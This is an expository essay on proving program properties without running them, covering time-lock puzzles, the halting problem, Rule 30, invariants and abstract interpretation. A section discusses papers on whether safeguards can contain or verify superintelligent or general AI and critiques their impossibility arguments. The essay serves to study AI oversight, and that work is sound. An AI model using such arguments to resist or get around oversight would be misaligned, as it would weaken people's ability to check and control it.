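# Proving what an unpredictable program will do without running it

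## Running a program and proving something about it

The text and input of a computer program that uses no randomness determine every step in advance, yet for some programs the only known way to find the result is to run them. Mathematicians have studied this mismatch since 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell which programs ever finish. Engineers have a practical interest in it because they want to know that a braking system or a bank's ledger will never go wrong before anyone switches it on. This led to formal verification, the branch of computer science that establishes facts about programs by mathematical proof instead of by trial. Formal verification has had real successes, even though Turing's theorem means that no method can settle every question about every program.

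A *program* is a finite list of rules. Its *state* at any moment is a full description of the data the computer running it holds and the place it has reached in the list. A *step* is one application of the rules, which turns one state into the next. If the program stops, its *output* is whatever it leaves behind. For a program meant to keep going, the state after some given number of steps serves as the output. A *property* is a statement about the program's behaviour that many different outputs could satisfy, such as "the answer is even" or "it never reaches state X".

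The standard mathematical model of computation is the Turing machine. Its head reads the symbol in one cell of a tape, then follows a finite table to write a symbol, move left or right, and change its internal state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, this simple machine can compute whatever any other reasonable kind of computer can, so limits on what Turing machines can compute also apply to laptops.

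### The record of a run is already a proof

A simple program squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number N, keeps only the remainder, and repeats these steps on that remainder. With N = 77 and a starting value of 2, the first three values are 2, 4 and 16. The square of 16 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77, so the next value is 25. The square of 25 leaves 9, and the square of 9 leaves 4, so the values 4, 16, 25, 9 repeat forever. Counting the initial 2 as step 0, the value at step 10 is 16.

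To convince someone who doubts that last claim, you could write down all eleven values and let them check each squaring. A complete record of a run is a proof of the output, as rigorous as any other in mathematics, and its only drawback is its length. Checking it takes as many squarings as the run did, although many people could split the checking, one line each, whereas the run had to be done in order.

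A ten-step proof is easy to read, but nobody will read one with 80 trillion steps, a figure that comes up again below. So when we ask what we can prove about a program without running it, we are asking whether there is a shorter proof of its output or, if not, of some other property worth proving.

### A fact that holds at every step

Suppose the doubter asks whether the value 3 ever turns up. That is a question about a property, and it has a short answer.

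The proof uses the remainder each value leaves when divided by 7 (its value "modulo 7"). Subtracting multiples of 77 does not change this remainder, because 7 divides 77. The squares of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leave remainders of 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so no square leaves 3. Every value after the first is a square minus some multiple of 77, so 3 can never appear at step 10 or any later step. The starting value leaves a remainder of 2. The statement "the current value leaves 0, 1, 2 or 4 modulo 7" is therefore true at the start, and every step preserves it. Computer scientists call such a statement an *invariant*.

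This invariant leaves open 44 of the 77 possible values, although the run visits only five of them. It is also too weak to prove some true claims. For example, the run never reaches the value 1, but the invariant does not exclude it because 1 is a square. To rule it out, somebody has to think of a sharper invariant. A remainder of 2 squares to 4, and a remainder of 4 squares to 16, which leaves 2 again, so the remainders alternate between 2 and 4 forever.

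For an N as small as 77, you could simply run the program until the values repeat. For an N of six hundred digits, the values would almost certainly not repeat within anyone's lifetime, but the argument from squares would be no harder to state. That argument uses a factor of N, in this case 7, and the factors of a large N may be unknown. The value 3 can be ruled out without them by using the Jacobi symbol, a quantity equal to 1, −1 or 0 that anyone can calculate quickly for a given number and a given N without factoring N. A square never has the symbol −1, and 3 has the symbol −1 with respect to 77, so 3 never appears. The value 6 also never appears, because it is not a square modulo 7, but its Jacobi symbol is 1, so this test does not rule it out.

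A *proof assistant*, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It does not need to run the program the proof is about. The argument about squares modulo 7 takes a few lines, and once the software has accepted it, the proof covers runs of every length.

### A shortcut for whoever knows the factors

The output also has a short proof for anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. After 10 squarings the value is 2^(2^10), or 2^1024, modulo 77. Powers of 2 repeat every 3 places modulo 7 and every 10 places modulo 11, so they repeat every 30 places modulo 77. Since 1,024 is 34 × 30 + 4, 2^1024 leaves the same remainder as 2^4, which is 16. The same method gives the value after one million squarings. The exponent is then 2^1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 30, as about twenty squarings will show. The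 value is therefore 2^16 modulo 77, which is 9.

All of this depends on knowing that 77 is 7 × 11. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) used that dependence in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* to lock a message so that nobody could read it before a set time had passed. In their scheme, the sender picks two large secret primes p and q, publishes their product n, and uses the result of t squarings modulo n to hide the key to the message. The sender can do this in moments by reducing the huge exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). In the small example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, which works as well as 30 because 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by either. Everyone else has to square t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. For a modulus of 2,048 binary digits, a typical size, the sender needs about two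 thousand multiplications, while the solver may need trillions.

The claim that there is no shortcut therefore depends on what the solver knows, and it is also a conjecture. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that "there seems to be no faster way", and thirty years later nobody has proved it. Finding (p − 1)(q − 1) from n is provably as hard as factoring n, but perhaps a solver could speed up the squarings without finding that number.

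Katz, Loss and Xu closed part of this gap in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*. They considered algorithms that produce new values only by multiplying or inverting earlier ones, and that show each such operation. Each step can at most double the exponent, so an algorithm that reaches the right value in fewer than t steps must have used a different, smaller exponent. The difference between the two exponents is enough to factor N. In the small example, 2^4 and 2^1024 both leave 16 modulo 77, and their exponents differ by 1,020, so 2^1020 leaves 1. Halving the exponent gives 2^510, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2^255, which leaves 43. Subtracting 1 from 43 gives 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Any algorithm of this kind that took fewer than t steps would therefore reveal the factors of N, so none exists if factoring is hard.

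This link to factoring may be weak evidence, since real algorithms can do more than multiply, and the same paper supports that concern. Katz and colleagues proved that when an algorithm has to state only how its final answer is composed from the inputs, and not the intermediate steps, no such link is possible unless factoring is easy anyway. Mathematicians have proved far less without assumptions. *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* (Wesolowski and Williams, 2020) showed that a circuit for a single squaring of 2,048-bit numbers must be at least 12 logic gates deep. New theorems still assume the conjecture, including one of the hardness results in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026).

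Premises of this kind sometimes fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the announcement doesn't show whether repeated squaring is affected.

### Undecidable, irreducible, intractable

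People run these three words together, and they mean quite different things.

A yes-or-no question asked of all programs is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that it is undecidable. The difficulty lies only with programs that never stop, because a run that stops is itself a finite proof of stopping, while an endless run never produces a finished record. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute, such as "always gives an even answer", that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly sort all programs by whether they have such a property. The theorem concerns the answers a program gives for its inputs, so it does not cover facts about the program's text, such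 as its length.

Any question about repeated squaring modulo a given N is decidable. There are only N possible values, so the sequence must eventually repeat, and running it long enough will show whether 3 appears.

An *irreducible* computation is one that we can carry out, but only by going through every step. An *intractable* one needs too much time or equipment in practice, which depends on the budget and the year. In 1999 Rivest published a time-lock puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, meant to last 35 years. According to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it after three years and three months of computing, and a second group needed two months on special hardware. Fabrot used an ordinary desktop processor. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that the challenge of doing all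 the squarings "remains unbroken", although each one now took less time. The puzzle was no longer intractable, but as far as anyone knows, the solvers still had to take every step.

A task can also be intractable without being sequential. Rivest and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler lock, in which the solver tries every possible key. The search can require any amount of work, but the guesses don't depend on one another, so a thousand computers finish it a thousand times faster.

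### What "no faster than running it" means

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s, said roughly that the only way to know the state after n steps is to take the n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found this too imprecise to prove anything with. For example, a program could pass through slightly altered versions of all the states and correct the last one at the end. It would technically avoid the original path, but it wouldn't be a real shortcut. A definition based only on speed also fails, because a program might take just as long as the simulation while doing something unrelated.

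Their definition goes as follows. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, or more generally any computable function on the whole numbers.

- An *enumerating* machine for f writes down f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, in order, on its way to f(n). This is simulation. The machine is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine beats it by more than a constant factor.
- An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes down a series of intermediate results in order, not necessarily the true values, from each of which one fixed auxiliary program can recover the matching f(i). The recovery must take negligible time compared with the average cost of a step in the efficient simulation.
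- The function f is *computationally irreducible* if every machine that computes it is an approximation in this sense.

From this they prove that no machine computing an irreducible f can beat the efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. If the auxiliary program converts each of the machine's intermediate results as it appears, the combined machine enumerates the true values and takes hardly any longer than the original. The combined machine cannot beat the efficient simulation, which gives the bound on the original.

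Many systems that look complicated fail the test. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which changes colour at every step according to its own colour and its neighbours'. Simulating n steps of the automaton called Rule 158 from a single black cell takes on the order of n² cell updates, but row n follows a regular pattern that a program can write out directly in time proportional to n. Nobody has found such a pattern for a few other rules, including Rule 30. This suggests that they are irreducible but doesn't prove it, and a candidate can turn out to be weaker than it first looked. The 2011 list included the decimal digits of 2^n, but Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, pointed out that a machine computing 3^n can skip many of the earlier powers, since 3^(2n) is 3^n times itself, and that the same is true of powers of 2. He also loosened the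 definition so that a function can count as irreducible when the path is unavoidable for infinitely many n, and reserved "strongly irreducible" for functions where it is unavoidable for every n. According to Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, proving that even one irreducible function exists was still an open problem.

Even a proof would concern only f(n), the exact output. Zwirn himself cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on automata that seem to have no shortcut but whose large-scale properties become predictable when one groups neighbouring cells and ignores the fine detail.

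Repeated squaring does not meet the definition for any fixed N, because the definition covers all machines, including those with a shortcut for that N built in. With N = 77, a machine with the cycle 4, 16, 25, 9 built in needs only the remainder when n is divided by 4. For a six-hundred-digit N, a machine with the two prime factors built in also exists, even if nobody alive could write it down. The time-lock puzzle requires only that the person trying to open it does not have that machine. In a scheme by Pietrzak (2019), the solver can attach a proof of about ten kilobytes, which others can check in a moment without repeating the work.

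## The view that only running the program will tell

A *universal* machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable starting state. Laptops are universal apart from their limited memory. Wolfram spent decades running very simple rules on computers and came to think that universality is common, though scientists had long assumed that only carefully designed systems had it. Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest cellular automata, turned out to be universal, and so did a Turing machine with only two internal states and three symbols.

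Wolfram argued from this in *A New Kind of Science* that no predictor can always find out what a universal system will do in fewer steps than the system takes. If one could, the universal system could emulate it and reach its own future states sooner than it reaches them, which is absurd. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. An AI that predicts a system is also doing a computation, and according to his Principle of Computational Equivalence that computation is at most as sophisticated as the system's own. He concluded that no AI, however clever, can systematically predict such a system in fewer steps than the system takes.

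The emulation argument has a gap because emulation takes extra time. If a universal system needs a thousand steps to imitate one step of the predictor, a predictor ten times faster than the system leads to no contradiction. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, also pointed out that universality concerns only what a system can do from some starting state, not how long any particular computation takes. Computer scientists have a more careful argument that uses a program designed to do something other than what its predictor predicts.

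### A program that does the opposite

Suppose somebody offers a program that reads the text of any program together with an input, always finishes, and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". The standard proof that no such predictor exists goes like this:

1. Write a new program, D, that takes the text of some program p as its input.
2. Have D run the predictor on p, with p's own text as p's input.
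3. If the predictor answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If it answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Give D its own text as input. If the predictor answers "stops", D runs forever, and if it answers "runs forever", D stops. The predictor is wrong either way.

Step 2 is possible because the predictor is a program, so D can contain a copy of it. The proof holds whether the predictor uses simulation, a search for mathematical proofs, a neural network or any other method. The same trick works against a program that predicts output. In that case, D prints 0 if the predictor predicts 1, and prints 1 otherwise.

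The argument starts with a predictor and builds D from it. Anyone who sees that predictor's answer about D knows what D will do, and a second predictor could include the right answer as a special case. The second predictor would then fail on a different program, built from it in the same way. So every predictor fails on some program, but the proof does not produce a single program that every predictor gets wrong or leaves unanswered. A predictor can avoid ever giving a wrong answer by sometimes giving no answer.

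### The same argument with a time limit

The halting problem involves runs of unlimited length, but no real computer has unlimited time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns dealt with limited runs in 1965, in a result now called the time hierarchy theorem.

Suppose a program p is n symbols long, and we want to know whether it answers "yes" within n³ steps when its input is its own text. This question is decidable, since we can run p for n³ steps and look. Now suppose a predictor could answer it correctly for every p in n² steps. Let D be the program that runs this predictor on its input and then gives the opposite answer. With overhead, D takes perhaps a few hundred times n² steps. That could exceed n³ if D's text is short, but we can pad D with comments until n is large enough. When D runs on its own text, it then finishes within n³ steps and gives the opposite of the predictor's answer.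 The predictor is therefore wrong about D, so no predictor can answer the question correctly for every program in n² steps.

The argument works for any two time limits that are far enough apart. For Turing machines, the standard proof needs a gap slightly larger than a logarithmic factor, because one machine takes extra time to simulate another.

This is the strongest theorem in support of the view, because it proves that no method solves a certain problem much faster than simulation. But the problem covers all programs at once, and the theorem doesn't identify any natural program that is hard to predict. It also doesn't establish irreducibility as Zwirn and Delahaye define it, because it bounds the time a predictor needs without showing that the predictor must pass through the intermediate states.

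### From halting to other behaviour

The proof of Rice's theorem turns a checker for some other property of what programs compute into a solution of the halting problem.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it gives an even answer to every input. Given any program M and input w, we can write a program N that runs M on w, throws away the result, and then prints 2 whatever its own input was. We can write N without running M. If M stops on w, N gives an even answer to every input, and if M never stops on w, N never answers at all. Checking N would therefore decide whether M stops on w. Since no program can decide that in every case, the checker cannot exist.

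The proof also works for properties that don't involve even numbers, because instead of printing 2, N could go on to behave like any program that has the property. The proof assumes that a program that never answers lacks the property. If such a program has it, as with "never prints an odd number", we use the opposite property instead.

### Applying the theorems to AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a reliable safeguard around a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds. Their safeguard would read a program R and an input D describing the state of the world, then block the run if R would harm humans and allow it otherwise. They then described a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine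 on some input and harms people if that run ever stops. A safeguard that always judged such programs correctly would determine whether any Turing machine stops on a given input, which would solve the halting problem.

The proof is the one just given for Rice's theorem, with the harmful routine in place of printing 2. It covers all programs R and all inputs D. It does not depend on intelligence and would apply to any ordinary programming language with one dangerous command. It rules out only a safeguard that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A safeguard that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would never let a harmful one through, but it would also block some harmless ones.

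Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs" and so is useless for a machine that has to deal with the whole world. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering, and their theorem doesn't support it. The theorem also doesn't support their statement that a solution must simulate the program. They illustrated the difficulty with some 40 tiny Turing machines that nobody had then proved to run forever, but mathematicians have since settled those cases.

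In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) instead makes a claim about how much computation it takes to check safety. Yao defines a policy as a function from inputs to outputs, and calls it safe if it never gives a harmful output. According to Yao, checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. One input that produces a harmful output proves a policy unsafe, but every known method for confirming that a policy is safe requires, in the worst case, something close to an exhaustive search of the inputs. There are more possible inputs of 300 binary digits than atoms in the observable universe. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk that they cannot check, or find a different approach to safety.

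This claim is about the hardest cases among all the policies that a sufficiently flexible system could represent, and it depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP. A given policy may be easy to check, as is one that always outputs "stop". Checking that a circuit never produces a forbidden output is a coNP-complete problem, but chip designers routinely solve the cases they meet.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered a single fixed verifier, a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. A case consists of an input, the AI's output and the policy the output must satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proved that, for every sufficiently large n, the verifier cannot prove that any particular case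 both complies with its policy and has complexity greater than n.

To see why, suppose the verifier could prove such a statement with n equal to one billion. A short program could search the verifier's proofs for one like this and print the case named in it. That program needs to contain only the verifier's rules and the number n, which might take a few million binary digits. So the case has a description far shorter than a billion digits, and the statement the verifier proved is false.

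Hasan's argument doesn't show that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The difficulty comes entirely from having to prove that a case is complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a fixed theory cannot prove any particular string to be more complex than some threshold. Proving compliance alone may be trivial. For example, the policy might be "keep the speed below 50", and the case might consist of a long, random-looking camera recording and the output "speed 30". The recording makes the case highly complex, yet anyone can check that 30 is less than 50. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output, but a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs, so the remedy would face the same limit if Hasan's conclusion were right.

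*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that safety certification and generality conflict. For systems that stay fixed, the argument applies Rice's theorem to all programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether any one finite system is safe, though the search may be too long to carry out. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite configurations.

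The paper then considers systems that rewrite themselves. It assumes a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita derives from this a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy", in which only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

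A small counterexample shows that this last step fails. Let "safe" mean giving an even answer to every input. Let the modification rule add 4 to any answer that is a multiple of 4, and add 1 to any other answer. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns a program that always answers 2, which is safe, into one that always answers 3. Now start with a program that always answers 0. Its successors answer 4, 8, 12 and so on, so the behaviour never stops changing. But every answer is a multiple of 4, and therefore even, so we can prove in advance that every program in the sequence is safe. The theorem is about all starting programs, and it doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

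### Rule 30

None of these theorems picks out one particular system and shows that only running it will tell. Wolfram's favourite candidate for such a system is Rule 30, a cellular automaton on an endless row of black and white cells. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell's next colour is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's current colour. If both are white, its next colour is the same as the left-hand neighbour's. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

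new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about it:

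- Does it stay non-periodic forever?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of work?

All three were still open in autumn 2026. The experimental evidence favours "yes" to each. The column does not become periodic within the first billion steps, and 500,025,038 of those billion cells are black. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column without finding a shortcut. But long runs can mislead. Wolfram describes another automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least the next million.

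The third question is whether this column is irreducible, so irreducibility is still a conjecture even for its best-known example. If the answer is yes, a method much faster than direct simulation could still exist. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth row, so a method that took n steps would be a thousand times faster at row 1,000. Wolfram himself expects that some method takes fewer than n² steps.

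Mathematicians have proved facts about Rule 30 that no run could establish. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that, from any finite starting pattern with at least one black cell, at most one column can ever become periodic. Her proof uses the rule to work from right to left. A cell's current and next colours and its right-hand neighbour's current colour determine its left-hand neighbour's current colour. So two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, then the one beyond that, and so on.

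Suppose two adjacent columns both repeat with some common period after step T. Every column to their left must then repeat with the same period after step T. But the left edge of the pattern moves outwards by one cell per step, so a column far enough to the left stays white for a whole period after step T and turns black when the edge reaches it. A column with that period would have to stay white forever, so the two adjacent columns cannot both repeat. A similar argument covers columns that are not adjacent.

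*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) showed that no column can settle on one colour forever. If a column stayed black, the rule would force the column to its left to stay white, and having two periodic columns would contradict Jen's theorem. For the harder case, white, Condrey worked out exactly which starting rows keep a chosen cell white forever. Apart from the all-white row, they all have infinitely many black cells to the left of that cell, which no finite pattern has. The result leaves open whether a column can repeat with a period of two or more, so it does not answer the first prize question.

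Some cells of Rule 30 have exact shortcuts. The diagonals that run parallel to the edges of the pattern all become periodic, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives formulas for some of them. Counting the right edge as the first diagonal, the eighth repeats every 32 rows. Since one million is a multiple of 32, the cell seven places in from the right edge in row 1,000,000 is white, as this diagonal was in row 0. Nersissian also proved that the periods grow without limit on deeper diagonals. The centre column keeps crossing deeper diagonals, so these formulas do not settle its behaviour.

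### What survives when the detail goes

Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning aspects of its behaviour that take little work to predict. He thinks this is why science is possible at all. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a systematic way to look for such pockets in cellular automata, which they call *coarse-graining*. They divided an automaton's row of cells into blocks of N cells and gave each block a single colour according to a fixed scheme. They then checked whether a block's colour N steps later depends only on the current colours of that block and its two neighbours. If it does, the row of blocks follows a cellular automaton of its own, which predicts the block colours exactly.

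Rule 146, for example, turns a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise the cell becomes white. The resulting pattern looks random. We can group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black.

Three adjacent cells can all be black after a step only if the five cells around them were all black before it. The patterns 001 and 100 cannot contribute, because either one forces a white cell among the three. Three steps earlier, then, all nine cells in the block and its two neighbours must have been black. So a block is black after three steps exactly when all three blocks were black before. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest automata, in which black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

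This gives predictions that hold forever, without anyone having to simulate the random-looking detail. If the longest black run in the starting row has 20 cells, then from step 9 onwards no three adjacent cells are all black, because three adjacent black cells at step 9 would need a run of 21 at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 simplest rules, including the universal Rule 110, although they could predict little about it. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur in Rule 110's starting row but never afterwards, so a scheme that marks only that sequence produces an all-white picture from the first step on. This is still a proof about every future state of a system that can carry out any computation.

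Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 of the rules, including Rule 30. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power, and argued that almost every automaton becomes coarse-grainable at a large enough scale. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for all coarse-grainings between the 256 simplest rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones but none for those 16 rules, though nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no coarse-graining.

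A coarse-graining can be used to predict only the features that its scheme preserves. Under Rule 146, the picture in blocks of three may soon turn entirely white while the individual cells continue to change in complicated ways, so the blocks don't help predict the colour of a particular cell. Machine learning showed a similar limit when Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network continued the simple patterns correctly but the complicated ones only roughly.

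Wolfram replies that we can't always keep to the predictable questions, because studying nature often requires asking the others. That is a good answer for a physicist, who can't choose how the weather behaves, but a programmer can write a program whose important properties are easy to prove.

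## The view that properties can be proved from invariants

Engineers who verify programs rarely need to know which state a program will be in at step one million. They want a guarantee that it never enters a state that counts as a failure. To prove this, it is enough to find a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the starting state.
2. Whenever S contains a state, it also contains the next one.
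3. S contains no bad state.

The run starts in S, and every step from a state in S leads to another state in S, so the run never leaves S. Since S contains no bad state, the program never reaches one. The proof only has to cover a single step, so it is the same length for a run of a trillion steps as for a run of ten. If the program has several possible starting states, or several possible next states from a state in S, then S must contain all of them.

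An invariant is a description of such a set. In the squaring example, S was the set of values that leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and the bad state was the value 3.

Every program that never goes wrong has a suitable S, namely the set of states it reaches. But listing those states may take as much work as running the program. The hard part is finding a set, usually a larger one, whose description is simple enough for someone to check the second condition.

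### An unbroken block of 1s

Here is a Turing machine with two internal states, A and B, and four rules:

- A0 (in state A, reading 0): write 1, move left, switch to B.
- A1 (in state A, reading 1): write 1, move right, stay in A.
- B0 (in state B, reading 0): write 1, move right, switch to A.
- B1 (in state B, reading 1): write 1, move left, stay in B.

It starts in state A on a tape of 0s. The first seven steps look like this, with brackets around the cell under the head:

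```
start   A    0  0  0 [0] 0  0
step 1  B    0  0 [0] 1  0  0
step 2  A    0  0  1 [1] 0  0
step 3  A    0  0  1  1 [0] 0
step 4  B    0  0  1 [1] 1  0
step 5  B    0  0 [1] 1  1  0
step 6  B    0 [0] 1  1  1  0
step 7  A    0  1 [1] 1  1  0
```

Suppose we want to prove that no gap ever appears between the 1s. Let S contain the all-0 tape, together with every tape whose 1s form one unbroken block and whose head is in that block or on the 0 just beyond either end. The starting state is in S, and no tape in S has a gap. That leaves the second condition, which we check for each rule:

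- A0. The head reads 0, so it is just outside the block, or the tape is all 0s. Writing a 1 lengthens the block by one cell, or starts a new block. The head is now on a cell of the block, so one move left takes it to another cell of the block or to the 0 just beyond it.
- A1. The head reads 1, so it is in the block, and writing a 1 changes nothing. One move right keeps it in the block or takes it just beyond the right end.
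- B0. The 1 lengthens the block, as with A0, and one move right leaves the head in the block or just beyond it.
- B1. The tape doesn't change, as with A1, and one move left leaves the head in the block or just beyond it.

So the 1s never have a gap. This machine is simple enough to predict exactly (it writes its nth 1 at step 1 + n(n − 1)/2), but the proof didn't use that formula, the directions of the moves, or the changes of state. The same argument therefore covers a machine with a thousand states, as long as every rule writes a 1. Computer searches for sets like S have also shown that many less orderly Turing machines never stop.

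### Loops in ordinary programs

Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 turned this idea into a method for everyday programs. Most of the difficulty comes from loops, which repeat some instructions an unknown number of times. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. A proof must again show three things: the invariant holds when the loop begins, each pass preserves it, and when the loop ends, it implies the result the programmer wanted.

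*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reverses the digits of a whole number by moving them one at a time from one number, cur, to another, res. Starting from 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give the right answer. This is true at the start, when no digit has moved. Each pass carries out one step of the reversal, so it doesn't change what the finished answer would be. When cur reaches 0, there is nothing left to move, so res is the answer. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, found this invariant by itself and wrote the full proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes.

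An invariant like this shows that the program never gives a wrong answer, but not that it finishes. To prove that the loop ends, we need a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of digits left in cur.

### Letting a computer look for the set

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general method, *abstract interpretation*, with which a computer can find an S automatically. It runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and adds 2 for as long as x is below 100. An analyser that describes x by an interval might go through these steps:

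1. At the start, x lies in [0, 0]. Allowing for one pass gives [0, 2], and allowing for two gives [0, 4].
2. Instead of going on like this for 50 passes, the analyser tries [0, ∞). The Cousots called this jump *widening*. It lets the analysis finish even when the loop would run forever.
3. A pass happens only if x is below 100, so it starts from somewhere in [0, 99] and ends in [2, 101]. Adding the starting value gives [0, 101].
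4. Another pass from [0, 101] leads to nothing outside it, so this set meets the second condition.

The loop ends when x is at least 100, so the analyser concludes that x is then 100 or 101. This is correct but imprecise, because x always ends at exactly 100. If the program's next line would fail for x = 101, the analyser raises a false alarm. An analyser that also tracks whether x is even or odd would find that x is always even, so it would rule out 101 and raise no alarm. In 2003, the Cousots' group proved that flight-control software for the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines long, had no errors such as dividing by zero, using descriptions chosen to suit that program.

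*Model checking*, which two groups invented independently in the early 1980s, finds the reachable states exactly. The checker begins with the starting states and keeps adding every possible next state until no new ones appear or it finds a bad state. If it finds a bad state, it prints the path that led there. For repeated squaring modulo 77, it would collect 2, 4, 16, 25 and 9.

For a single run of a program without randomness, checking every reachable state is the same as simulation. It helps when many runs pass through the same states. For example, two ten-step programs running side by side can take their steps in 184,756 different orders. If all that matters is how far each program has got, the checker has only 121 combinations to visit. But each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so large systems quickly have too many to list. Many model checkers therefore store a formula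 that describes a whole set of states.

### Systems that change continuously

A swinging pendulum or a moving car has no "next state", so the second condition needs a different form. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie provided one in 2004 with the *barrier certificate*, a function B of the system's state. B is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it never increases as the system moves. The system therefore can't reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above zero.

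The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a simple case in an online discussion of formal methods. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point, obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx. We can simulate its motion, but we can also prove that its total energy stays the same, which limits the motion for all time. Writing v for the speed, the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

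Its rate of change is mv(dv/dt) + kx(dx/dt). Since m(dv/dt) = −kx and dx/dt = v, this equals −kxv + kxv, which is 0.

Suppose the mass is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 4 newtons per metre, and someone lets go of the weight half a metre from its resting point. The energy is 0.5 joules. At 0.6 metres the stretched spring alone would hold 0.72 joules, so the weight never gets that far. The barrier certificate is B = E − 0.5. Friction only lowers the energy, so the same certificate works with friction.

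A simulation can get this wrong. The simplest kind assumes that speed and force stay constant during each short time step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it multiplies this spring's energy by 1.0004 at each step. After 100 simulated seconds, the spring would appear to have about 55 times its true energy and to swing out to 3.7 metres. Better simulation methods avoid this error, but the proof doesn't depend on any of them. It does depend on the equation, and it doesn't show that a real spring obeys it.

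### False alarms and missing invariants

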